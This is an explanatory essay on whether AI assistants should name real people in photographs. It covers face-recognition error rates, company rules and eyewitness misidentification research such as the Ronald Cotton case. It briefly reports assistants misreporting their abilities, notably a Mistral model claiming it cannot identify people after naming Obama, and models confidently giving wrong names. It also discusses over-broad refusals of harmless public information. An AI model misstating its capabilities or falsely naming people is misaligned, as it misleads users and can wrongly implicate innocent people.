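# Should AI systems identify real people in images, and on what evidence?

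## What it means to name a person in a picture

Identifying a person in an image means saying which individual it shows, usually by name. Police officers, picture editors and historians have done this for about as long as there have been photographs. Anyone with a phone can now ask a multimodal assistant to do it, meaning an AI chatbot that takes images as well as text, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Some assistants answer, some refuse, and some have named the wrong person. Whether an assistant should answer, and how much evidence it should have first, depends on what kind of claim it would be making and where the name came from.

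A user might upload a still from a shop's security camera, in which a man in a grey coat lifts a sports bag off a counter, and ask who he is. The assistant might reply that he is a bearded man of about forty holding a bag, that he is Paul Harker (an invented name), or that he is Paul Harker stealing a bag.

Anyone can check a description such as "a man with a beard and a grey coat" against the picture. A mistake in it does little harm, because the description fits thousands of men and so doesn't identify anyone in particular. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), a paper on how AI agents could remember the people in a user's life, argues that a written description of a face loses much of what is needed to recognize the person.

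The image alone cannot establish that the man in the coat is Harker. That takes evidence linking the face to him, such as a reference photograph, a reliable caption or a witness who knows him. Accusing him of theft also takes evidence that the bag belonged to someone else, that he had no permission to take it, and that the still is genuine and shows the day in question. If the man is Harker but the bag is his own, the name is right and the accusation is still a false attribution, a term that covers both giving the wrong name and tying a named person to something they did not do.

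### Where a name can come from

An assistant can reach a name by at least four routes, and the user often cannot see which one it took.

Models trained on captioned pictures from the web learn which faces go with which names. Rubab, Tong and Ross measured this in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers, which are close together when the phrase fits the picture. The researchers gave it photographs of celebrities and a list of 500 names, and for each photograph they took the name whose numbers were closest to the picture's. This name was correct 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The method was much less accurate for people with few pictures. On a second set of web photographs, accuracy was 87.1% for people with more than fifty pictures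 in the set and 16.0% for people with one.

A harder trial left half of the celebrities off the list, so the right response to their faces was to give no name. With a cut-off strict enough that CLIP named only 1% of those faces, it correctly named 55.5% of the pictures of people on the list. Unless Harker is famous, he is like the people left off the list, and the name CLIP matches most closely to his face will be someone else's.

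AI systems sometimes name a person from the scene rather than the face. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked 36 multimodal models who was in the picture. Six models named the original person on at least half of the pictures, and one did so in 72.7% of its answers. Failure to distinguish the faces does not fully explain this. When shown only the cropped faces, the model Kimi-K3 could tell the new face from the old in 55 of 119 cases, yet it judged the full photographs in those 55 cases authentic 63.6% of the time. The models apparently took the name from the familiar scene, and a user who reads "that is John F. Kennedy" cannot tell whether the model recognized Kennedy's face or only the scene.

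Another way to name a person in a picture is to compare the face with a gallery, a collection of images already labeled with names. Police forces do this with arrest photographs. The comparison can fail if the picture is poor, the gallery image has the wrong name, or the person is not in the gallery. The last of these causes most of the problems and is discussed in more detail below.

People easily confuse two kinds of web search. A reverse-image search looks for other copies of the same picture. It finds nothing if the picture is new, and if the picture is old it returns whatever captions people have given it, including false ones. A face search engine looks for other pictures of the same face, using the web as its gallery. At least one online service offered this to anybody by 2024, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific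 advisory body in the United States. The engine returns similar faces and the web pages they appear on, which may not include a name. A person or program then has to work out the name from whatever label the gallery photograph carries. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the examples of "Bob on LinkedIn" and the third face in a picture from the wedding of Charles and Camilla.

Contextual identification relies on captions, name tags, places or news reports rather than the face. Its advantage is that the assistant can point to the caption and the user can check it. It goes wrong when the caption is false or the name tag belongs to somebody else in the frame. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports a similar error, in which a model identified a hotel flying a European Union flag as the European Union, though errors that extreme were rare. A true caption can also mislead. Bao and colleagues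 inserted public figures into photographs of events they could not have attended, then added a sentence giving the real event and date. The sentence helped no model pick out the inserted person in more than two additional forgeries out of 145.

### Verification, face search and the similarity score

Face recognition compares measurements of faces to judge whether two images show the same person. It has two main forms. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, which the National Academies describe with the question "Are you who you claim to be?" A phone does this when its owner looks at it. Face search is a one-to-many comparison, with the question "Is this person known to us?" In a face search, the security still is the probe image, the picture of the unknown person, and the software compares it with everyone in the gallery. A user can also ask an AI assistant in plain words whether two photographs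 show the same person. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) put this to openly available models as a yes-or-no question, and the models did clearly worse than dedicated systems.

Most dedicated face recognition systems share a design. The software finds the face and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns this image into a list of numbers called a template. A short piece of code then measures how close two templates are and outputs a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike.

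Each maker picks its own scale for the score, which is not the probability that the two faces belong to one person. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and one from 0 to 19,000. Grother, who works at NIST, the US standards institute that tests these systems, ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2025 gave 0.4118, which counts as a strong match because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would score as high on that system. One from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high on that system. A low score doesn't establish that the faces belong to different people, since a blurred photograph of the right man can score as badly as a sharp photograph of the wrong one.

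To turn a score into a decision, the system's owner sets a threshold and treats anything above it as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system treats two people as the same person, but makes it miss more true matches. Grother calls this a matter of policy, and the right setting does depend on which mistake does more harm. A phone maker sets the threshold high. Apple, for example, puts the chance that a random stranger can unlock someone's phone at about 1 in a million, and warns that the chance is greater for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

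Criminal investigators usually set no threshold. Local policy sets how many of the most similar faces their system returns, and a person looks through them. In Britain, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), a trained operator compares the returned images with the probe image, and an investigating officer then reviews any match together with the rest of the evidence.

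### When the right person is not in the gallery

A search without a threshold ranks the gallery by resemblance, so some face always comes first. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, point out that this happens whether or not the right person is in the gallery, and that the score alone does not reliably show which is the case. If Paul Harker has never been arrested, a search for him in arrest photographs will still rank another man first, and that man will look like him.

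The National Academies identify resemblance between different people as the main source of false matches. In a test they describe, researchers put a photograph of one woman among those of 12 million unrelated people and searched with a photograph of her sister. Every algorithm returned the woman as the closest match. Her score was lower than a true match would get, so a threshold could have rejected her, but a threshold could not reliably reject an identical twin.

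Strangers can also score close to a match, especially in a bigger gallery. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that as a gallery grows, wrong people's scores rise while right people's scores hardly change. The rise is slow, and the National Academies compare it to the way the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 will be only a little taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that heavy blur or very low resolution in the probe image can also raise the rate of false identifications.

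Galleries often hold several photographs of each person, which offers a partial remedy, because a chance likeness of beard, expression or lighting in one photograph should not carry over to the others. Bhatta and colleagues therefore checked where the top-ranked person's other photographs fell in the list. In a test on good-quality mugshots, with the right person present in half of the searches, when the top two photographs showed the same person there was about an 85% chance that the person being searched for was in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that this kind of agreement predicts better than a score threshold. The method still makes a fair number of errors, and it cannot be used where the gallery holds only one picture per person.

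The lookalike problem also weakens the most natural check, which is to compare the two photographs by eye. A detective who sees a resemblance learns little from it, because the search picked the man out for his resemblance. Evidence that does not depend on the likeness, such as a phone record or a receipt that puts him in the shop, would help corroborate the identification.

### How many of the matches are right

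Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people and the system's false match rate is 1 in 1 million per comparison, the figure Apple gives for its phones. Suppose too that there is a 50% chance that the man in the probe image is in the gallery, and that the system finds him 95% of the time if he is.

One search makes 10 million comparisons, so it should produce about 10 false matches. It should also produce an average of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true ones. Over many such searches, about 4.5% of returned matches would be right (0.475 ÷ 10.475). An error rate that works well for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, therefore works poorly for naming a stranger in a search this large.

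A match is more likely to be correct if the false match rate is a hundred times lower, or if the man is more likely to be in the gallery.

| False match rate per comparison | Chance he is in the gallery | Expected false matches | Expected true matches | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 0.1 | 0.475 | 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | 10 | 0.0475 | 0.5% |
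| 1 in 100 million | 5% | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 32% |

The 50% is the least certain number here. Detectives who search arrest photographs for a burglar may have some reason to expect him there. A user who asks an assistant about a stranger on a train has much less reason to think the stranger is among the people the assistant could name.

The sums also assume one photograph per person and treat every match above the threshold alike. They hold the 95% fixed, although raising the threshold to cut false matches would also lose some true ones. Finally, they treat the comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a false match. Noblis (2016), an American research organisation, gives the usual formula on that basis. With a false match rate *f* and *N* people in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. That is practically 100% at a rate of 1 in 1 million and about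 9.5% at 1 in 100 million. Real comparisons are not independent or equally risky, because a bad probe image can raise many scores at once, a twin in the gallery is almost certain to produce a false match, and false match rates differ between groups of people. The average of ten false matches is still correct if 1 in 1 million is the true average rate for the picture being searched, but the formula is not.

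Ranking the results improves the odds. If the right man always ranks first when the system finds him, the top result is correct in 47.5% of searches at the looser rate. In nearly all the other searches, the top result is an innocent person.

### How sure the law asks people to be

Courts and police have long had to decide how much evidence is enough, and four of their standards are useful for comparison. Reasonable suspicion, which allows American police to stop someone briefly, requires specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch. Probable cause, which they need for an arrest, requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil suits, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, requires evidence that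 leaves a reasonable person with no real doubt of guilt.

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof that converts neatly into a number, anything over 50%. A match with a 4.5% chance of being right falls far short of that. An 83% match would seem to pass, but the 50% figure itself needs justifying. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, reports that most American police agencies, at least on paper, class a face search result as an investigative lead, a suggestion of whom to look into, and not as probable cause for an arrest.

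## Be My Eyes and the rules that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini follow

Blind people were among the earliest users of multimodal assistants, and they soon asked about faces. In March 2023 OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and low-vision people. Together they made Be My AI, which describes photographs a blind person takes with a phone and ran on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images as well as text. The main record of the feature's trial is OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a public account of how the model was tested before its wider release.

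### What the blind testers asked for

Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried Be My AI between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were asking for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, about one and a half each.

Testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person learns this by looking around a room or into a mirror. One tester wrote about what it meant to get descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

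The app stopped describing faces for part of the trial. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that OpenAI was not ready that July to offer face recognition or face analysis to the public, because some places require consent to use biometric data. The company was also concerned that harmful biases could affect what the model wrote about faces.

In the September card, OpenAI said it was still building a compromise in which Be My AI would describe people and their faces but not name them. The company hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do", while addressing concerns about privacy and bias.

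The trial is better evidence that users want descriptions than that they want names. Testers asked mainly about appearance, and OpenAI did not report how many also wanted to know who people were. But a description can leave out what the user needs to know. A blind woman looking through old photographs for one of her mother may hear that a woman of about sixty with short white hair is smiling at the camera, and still not know whether it is her mother.

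The comparison with sighted people also has limits. A sighted passenger on a crowded train might recognize a friend or an actor, but can't learn anyone else's name by looking. Equal access would therefore let a blind user identify relatives, colleagues and the president on television, but not the other passengers, since a sighted person couldn't name them by sight either.

Mistakes are a particular problem for blind users because they cannot check a description by looking at the image, as a sighted user could. Testers complained that the model made basic errors with misplaced confidence, and one said it had "very confidently" reported a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI and Be My Eyes reduced such errors during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. If the model told a blind user that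 a photograph showed her brother, she could switch to a human volunteer in the app to check. The volunteer could describe the face, or recognize a famous one, but would not know her brother without another picture of him to compare.

### Why a score of 0% meant refusal

Before the release, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would name people in photographs. For public figures it used two public collections of celebrity pictures and one of members of Congress. For what it called semi-private and private individuals, it used images of employees.

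OpenAI measured how often the model refused and how often it was right. To test accuracy, it had the model choose from five options. The company reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and could bring its accuracy down to 0%.

GPT-4V's score of 0% suggests that it was refusing to answer, and does not prove that it was unable to recognize anybody. A model that recognized none of the faces and picked one of five names at random would be right about 20% of the time. If a model refuses 98 questions out of 100, it can get at most two right, however many of the faces it can recognize.

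The test therefore does not show how many people GPT-4V could have named. It may well have been able to recognize many of the celebrities and few of the employees. Refusing in both cases hides the difference, which has some value for privacy. If an assistant refused only when it recognized a face, the refusal would reveal that it had recognized the person. But a user who reads "I can't identify this person" cannot tell whether the assistant is unable to recognize the person or is following a rule.

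Besides restricting names, OpenAI added refusals for most questions about a person's gender, race or age, and for what it called ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the picture and the user's text do not support. Its examples were asking what job a woman has, or which of several people is more dangerous. Saying that the man in the grey coat is "stealing a bag" would also be an ungrounded inference. OpenAI described this approach as conservative and hoped to let the model answer more questions about people in low-risk situations. The card's closing section described the refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

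OpenAI kept the rule for models released after GPT-4V. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that it had trained both models to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. Both got the top score of 1 on ordinary requests. On requests designed to get round the rule, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, while the older o1 scored 0.77. A lower score means the model broke the rule more often, but the scores don't measure whether the names it gave were correct.

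Less is public about OpenAI's current models. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with forbidden requests that combine text and images, but describes no test of person identification.

### What the companies' rules say in late 2026

Anthropic has the plainest rule. According to *Vision*, the company's documentation for Claude's image features, Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The sentence makes no exception for presidents, the dead or the user's own family. Anthropic lists this refusal as a limitation, alongside Claude's trouble counting objects and judging positions, although the refusal is the company's choice and the other two are weaknesses of the model.

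Read literally, the rule would also forbid identifying people from context, such as naming a woman whose name tag is legible in the picture. Claude may apply the rule more narrowly in practice. In July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 read the title on a film poster and then declined to identify the actors "based on their appearance alone". That wording suggests the refusal was about using faces, but one answer is weak evidence.

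OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents and are harder to summarize. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, govern what customers may do with its products. They forbid building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", which would cover a camera that names passers-by. They also forbid defamation, harassment and compiling private information about people without their authorization. Police need OpenAI's approval for any use.

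Both face recognition bans resemble prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act that OpenAI lists for its customers. The Act's ban on live identification covers law enforcement use and has exceptions, whereas OpenAI's wording applies to every user.

None of this is a rule about naming a celebrity. A student who asks which senator a newspaper photograph shows is not building a database or scanning a street. A developer who collects classmates' pictures from social media without asking, to recognize them later, plainly breaks the policy. A blind man whose phone names people as they walk towards him in a park may break it too, even if they are all his friends. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions, so an accessibility service could ask for an exemption, though the company's example is national security and law enforcement work.

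The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, deals with personal information more generally. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, the models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a model should give the office telephone number of the mayor of Toronto but withhold her personal one, and refusing to give the office number counts as a violation.

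That section does not mention photographs, but its reasoning applies to them fairly easily. A mayor's name is public in a picture of her cutting a ribbon, but it could be sensitive in one taken outside an addiction clinic, where it would tell the user something about her health. The privacy rule also had the highest authority in the Spec, so users and app developers could not switch it off. What counted as private still depended partly on context, which left some room for a blind user to ask about her own family.

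A separate provision covers material that users supply. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model may copy the names and telephone numbers into a spreadsheet, because OpenAI judged that reworking what a user already has adds little risk. A name printed under an uploaded photograph seems to belong in the same category. According to Anthropic, and to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, their assistants do not read an image file's metadata, so a caption stored there does not reach the model unless it is also visible in the picture.

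The same FAQ lists ten limitations of ChatGPT's image features, including rotated text and chess positions, but none concerns naming people. This omission does not show that OpenAI has no rule about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and the refusal training for o3 and o4-mini shows that a rule can exist without appearing in the documents most users would consult.

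The Spec has also changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another revision in October. If a user asks ChatGPT about a face, being clear would mean saying whether it does not know the name or will not give it.

### Gemini and five other models on the same four pictures

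Google's Gemini has named famous people much more readily. In July 2025, six models from different companies received the same four pictures and an instruction to name every notable person from left to right. The pictures showed Barack Obama during his 2008 campaign; a man who is not famous; Priscilla Chan with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg; and the four stars of a new *Fantastic Four* film on its poster.

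| Model | Obama | Man who is not famous | Chan and Zuckerberg | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene | Described the man | Described the scene | Named the film only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | No notable person | Correct | All four correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | No notable person | Correct names, wrong order | Four wrong names |
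| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | Correct | "Can't identify people" | One correct, one wrong | Five wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | No notable person | Correct | Characters' names |

The errors came from the models that gave names. Mistral's model identified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who looks nothing like her but has often been photographed with Zuckerberg, which may explain the error. For the poster, Llama named three actors from an earlier *Fantastic Four* film and the novelist Michael Chabon, with a warning that it was guessing from the title. Mistral's model gave five names for the four people on the poster and included no warning.

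Gemini named all four actors even though the poster came out after its training data ended. It could not have memorized the poster with its caption, so it must have used something else, such as the actors' faces or news of the casting, which was public by then.

None of the six models invented a name for the man who is not famous, although the picture had been his public profile photograph for years. This is reassuring, but the instruction asked only for notable people, which made declining easier than it would be if a user simply asked "Who is this?" Mistral's model told him that it could not identify people in images, which misleads users about what it can do, since it had named Obama when shown his picture.

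Four pictures are too few to rank the six models, all of which are now old. But the comparison shows that in mid-2025 the same request could get a refusal, a correct name or a wrong one, depending on the company. Bao and colleagues' test with altered faces showed that models still differed in 2026.

### Whether public figures should be an exception

A photograph of a president at a podium has usually appeared in many newspapers with the president's name underneath. A reverse-image search will find the name in seconds, so an assistant that refuses to give it keeps nothing secret. The refusal mildly inconveniences a student with an uncaptioned picture, but it is a bigger problem for a blind person, who cannot recognize the president by sight. OpenAI's example of the mayor's office phone number uses similar reasoning, treating a refusal to share harmless public information as a failure rather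 than caution.

It is hard to decide who counts as a public figure. A senator does, but it is less clear whether a town councillor, a woman whose video spread widely last week, or a man convicted of a crime thirty years ago does. A president's ten-year-old child has a famous face and a strong claim to privacy. OpenAI's 2023 test included a category of "semi-private" people, which suggests that it also saw a middle ground. The people users most want to identify after an attack were often unknown the day before, and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, has given wrong names in such cases.

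A president is a clear case even if other people are not. A company could allow its assistant to name heads of government and members of national legislatures, publish that list, and have the assistant refuse to name anyone else. The list would be somewhat arbitrary, since it might include an obscure member of parliament and leave out a world-famous singer. But it would be predictable, and the assistant would not have to judge how famous someone is.

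A more serious problem is that, even with a list, the assistant has to guess who a person is before it can decide whether the exception applies. Suppose Paul Harker, the invented man in the shop, looks like a well-known politician. The assistant mistakes him for the politician, finds the politician's name on the list, and gives that name. It never applies the privacy rule that should have protected Harker, and it wrongly identifies the politician as the person who lifted a bag from the shop counter.

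How often this happens depends on whose pictures people upload. In the test by Rubab and colleagues, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of the pictures of people on its list and wrongly named 1% of the pictures of everyone else. If an assistant did equally well, and 100 of every 1,000 uploaded faces belonged to people on the list, it would give about 56 correct names and 9 wrong ones, so roughly one name in seven would be wrong. If only 10 of the faces belonged to people on the list, it would give about 6 correct names and 10 wrong ones.

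These figures are only illustrative. Current assistants may recognize faces better than CLIP does, and the people missing from CLIP's list were also celebrities, not ordinary users' neighbours. But whatever the exact numbers, the rarer public figures are among the uploaded faces, the larger the share of faces identified as public figures that belong to someone else.

Correctly naming someone can still cause trouble if the picture is false. The models that Bao and colleagues tested were poor at spotting public figures who had been inserted into images, and Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. A president therefore has some interest in how an assistant describes a picture of him, even though his face is well known. The assistant could name him while making clear that it has not established that the event took place, since refusing to name him would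 not correct the false picture.

It can be unclear who is famous enough for an exception, but a published list can settle most cases. A stronger objection is that the assistant may mistake a lookalike for the person it names, however famous that person is. An exception is easiest to defend when something other than the face supports the name, such as a published copy of the same photograph with a reliable caption. The assistant can then show the user where the name came from, and it is much less likely to give a lookalike a politician's name.

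### People the user already knows

Even a generous exception for public figures would do little for the blind testers who asked about relatives and people they met. These testers would gain more from an assistant that recognized a small set of people they had chosen. A user could store labeled photographs of, say, fifty friends and relatives who had agreed to it, and the assistant would look for a match only among those fifty.

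False matches are much less likely in a gallery that small. At a false match rate of 1 in 1 million per comparison, comparing a stranger with fifty people would produce a false match about once in 20,000 searches, whereas a gallery of 10 million would produce about ten in every search. At a much looser rate of 1 in 10,000, the gallery of fifty would produce a false match about once in 200 searches.

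The real results would be worse for two reasons. Relatives resemble one another, so the assistant might confuse two sisters who are both in the album, or mistake a cousin who is not in it for one who is. General-purpose assistants also compare faces less accurately than dedicated systems, as Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found with openly available models, so the service would probably need dedicated software for the matching. The service could reduce the harm of a mistake by telling the user that a person "looks like your sister Anna" and letting the user confirm it by recognizing the person's voice or by asking.

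Such an album would also answer much of the privacy objection, because everyone in it would have agreed and the assistant would name nobody else. OpenAI's database rule depends on consent, so it would not forbid the album, though using it live in a public place might still break the ban on real-time identification. Anthropic's rule has no exception for consent, so as written, it would have Claude refuse to name even a user's own sister.

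## Ronald Cotton and the research on mistaken eyewitnesses

People recognize relatives and friends so easily that they tend to overestimate how well they can recognize strangers. Much of the research on this concerns crime witnesses, and psychologists often illustrate it with the case of Ronald Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison because a careful, honest witness picked the wrong man.

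### How Jennifer Thompson became certain

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. In the Frontline television documentary *What Jennifer Saw* (1997), she described trying to memorize his face so that she could identify him later. She switched on lights for a second at a time and looked at him in the glow of her stereo. She escaped through the back door, and the man raped another woman nearby the same night.

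Thompson helped the police make a sketch, which aired on the news. The next day an anonymous caller said it looked like Ronald Cotton, who worked at a seafood restaurant near both crime scenes. Cotton had a criminal record, including a conviction for attempted sexual assault at sixteen.

Detective Mike Gauldin showed Thompson photographs of six men and warned her that the attacker might not be among them. She took about five minutes. In CBS News' *Eyewitness* (2009), she compared the task to a multiple-choice test in which she ruled out one answer after another. Accounts differ on what she said when she made her choice. Gauldin remembered a firm statement that this was the man, but *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) quotes "I think this is the guy" from the memoir she later wrote with Cotton. The officers then told her they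 had thought the man she picked might be the attacker.

A few days later, Thompson viewed a live lineup of seven men. Cotton was the only one whose photograph she had already seen. She said it was between number four and number five, asked both to repeat their steps and lines, and chose number five, who was Cotton. (According to *Ronald Cotton*, a case summary from the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free innocent prisoners, she hesitated at the photo session. Cotton's lawyer, who was at the lineup, remembered her hesitating there.) An officer told her she had picked the same man as before. Thompson later told PBS that the man in her mind, the man in the picture and the man in front of her had "all blended together".

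The other woman chose number four, a volunteer nobody suspected. The jury at Cotton's trial in January 1985 never heard about that. Thompson, who by then had no doubts, testified, and the jury convicted Cotton in 40 minutes. The judge sentenced him to life plus 50 years.

In prison Cotton met Bobby Poole, another man from Burlington, who looked so much like him that kitchen staff mixed up their names. An inmate reported that Poole had admitted to both rapes. North Carolina's supreme court ordered a new trial because the first jury should have heard about the other woman's choice, but by the 1987 retrial she too was naming Cotton. With the jury out of the room, both women saw Poole and said he was not the man. A second jury convicted Cotton of both rapes.

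In 1995 DNA tests excluded Cotton and matched Poole, who pleaded guilty. Poole had not been in the photographs or the live lineup, so Thompson's only correct choice each time would have been to choose nobody.

The evidence that the police took as corroboration was weak. They found a shoe under Cotton's bed that might have shed a piece of foam found in Thompson's apartment, but the law professor who later represented him pointed out that the foam could have come from any of a thousand shoes in the county. They also found a flashlight like one the other woman had described, and Cotton gave a false alibi because he had confused two weekends. Thompson's second identification added even less, since she may have recognized Cotton from his photograph.

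### When the culprit is not in the lineup

Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, told CBS News that witnesses find it very hard to notice that the culprit is missing from a lineup and tend to pick whoever looks most like him. He had measured this in an experiment published in 1993. Two hundred people witnessed a staged crime, and half of them saw a lineup of six that included the culprit. Of these, 54% picked him, 25% picked someone else and 21% picked nobody.

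The other half saw the same lineup with the culprit removed and nobody in his place. If the people who would have picked him had noticed his absence, about 75% should have picked nobody, but only 32% did. The share who picked one particular innocent person rose from 13% with the culprit present to 38% without him.

Unlike a face search without a threshold, a witness can answer "none of them". Thompson had heard that she could give this answer, but she told CBS News that she had assumed the suspect was in front of her and that her job was to find him.

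### How feedback changes what witnesses remember

In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) tested the effect of remarks like the ones Thompson heard. They showed 352 people a security video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. All of them picked someone, so all were wrong. The researchers told some of them that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was a different person, and told the rest nothing.

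People who were told they were right later remembered having been more certain when they chose. They also reported having had a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of him, although everyone had watched the same video. Those who denied that the feedback had influenced them showed as large an effect as those who admitted it.

Wells described similar results to CBS News from a study with a deliberately shaky video of a man planting a bomb. Among people who picked an innocent man and were told nothing afterwards, very few were highly confident and about 4% said they had had a great view. When people who made the same mistake were told "Good, you picked the suspect", more than 40% were certain or nearly certain, and over a quarter said they had had a great view.

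This makes it hard to learn what doubts a witness originally had by asking later. In a newspaper article in 2000, five years after the DNA test, Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs. According to Wixted and Wells, the feedback effect is also weaker for witnesses who chose correctly, so praise narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong witnesses.

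Cotton's case was not unusual. In *Judges and Wrongful Convictions*, the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 161 trials in which witnesses had misidentified people whom DNA later cleared. Nearly all the witnesses were certain in court, but in 57% of the trials they said they had been unsure earlier or had first identified someone else. In 78% there was evidence that police had contaminated the identification, for example by hinting at whom to choose. The 57% figure may be too low because it relies partly on witnesses remembering their own doubts.

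### When a confident witness is likely to be right

For years many researchers told courts that a witness's confidence revealed little about accuracy. John Wixted, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in 2015 that this was wrong for confidence expressed at the first identification. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015) reports that Wells accused Wixted of picking the data that suited him. Wixted and Wells published a joint review in 2017.

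Wixted and Wells concluded that confidence is a good guide under five conditions, which they call "pristine":

- The lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is a filler, a person the police know to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may be absent.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
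- The witness states how confident they are immediately after choosing.

They combined 15 experiments in which people watched a mock crime and then saw a lineup designed to be fair. When witnesses picked the suspect with at least 90% confidence, the suspect was the culprit 97.1% of the time. At 20% confidence or less, the figure was 63.7%. In most of the experiments, half of the lineups included the culprit, so if witnesses had chosen at random, about 50% of the suspects they picked would have been the culprit.

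The 97.1% figure excludes every witness who picked a filler. That is reasonable for a court, because police do not charge fillers, but it overstates how accurate the witnesses were, since choosing a filler is also a mistake. In one of the experiments, by Brewer and Wells (2006), highly confident witnesses were right 84.9% of the time if filler choices count as errors. The lower figure is the better comparison for someone naming a stranger from a photograph, because there are no fillers and any wrong name belongs to a person who could come under suspicion.

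Results from real cases are similar. In Houston in 2013, officers who did not know who the suspect was ran 348 photo lineups, each with one suspect and five fillers. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. If they picked innocent suspects about as often as any single filler, roughly 3 of the 72 suspects (17 ÷ 5) were innocent, and about 96% of the suspect choices were correct. This is an estimate, since nobody knows for certain who was guilty. It also assumes that the lineups were fair, which the researchers checked for 30 of them.

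Accuracy falls sharply when the suspect stands out in the lineup. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right every time with fair lineups and 80% of the time with biased ones. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident witnesses were right about 86% of the time when everyone or no one in the lineup had the feature, and about 66% of the time when only the suspect did. These witnesses were less accurate than usual even with the fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

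A suspect can also stand out in a lineup because police found him through a likeness. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison after officers picked him out from a sketch that a victim had helped to make. He closely resembled the real attacker, so he also resembled her memory of the attacker. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also look like the sketch or security image that led police to the suspect. A lineup built around a face-search result needs the same precaution.

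The accuracy of an identification also depends on how often the culprit is in the lineup, just as the accuracy of a face search depends on the chance that the person sought is in the gallery. In the data Wixted and Wells used to work this out, highly confident identifications of a suspect stayed more than 90% accurate until fewer than 35% of lineups contained the culprit. At 35%, low-confidence identifications were only 63% accurate. An estimated 35% of lineups in Houston contained the culprit, so police who put people in lineups on weaker suspicion than in Houston could get many confident mistakes.

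### How often real lineups meet the conditions

Critics of the review mostly accept that a witness's initial confidence is informative in a well-run lineup, but they doubt that enough lineups are well run. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* summarizes a response by Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan, who noted that American police commonly follow some of the five conditions but not others. In 2015, according to The Marshall Project, thirteen states required that the officer running a lineup not know who the suspect was and that the officer record the witness's confidence. Twelve more states recommended these practices.

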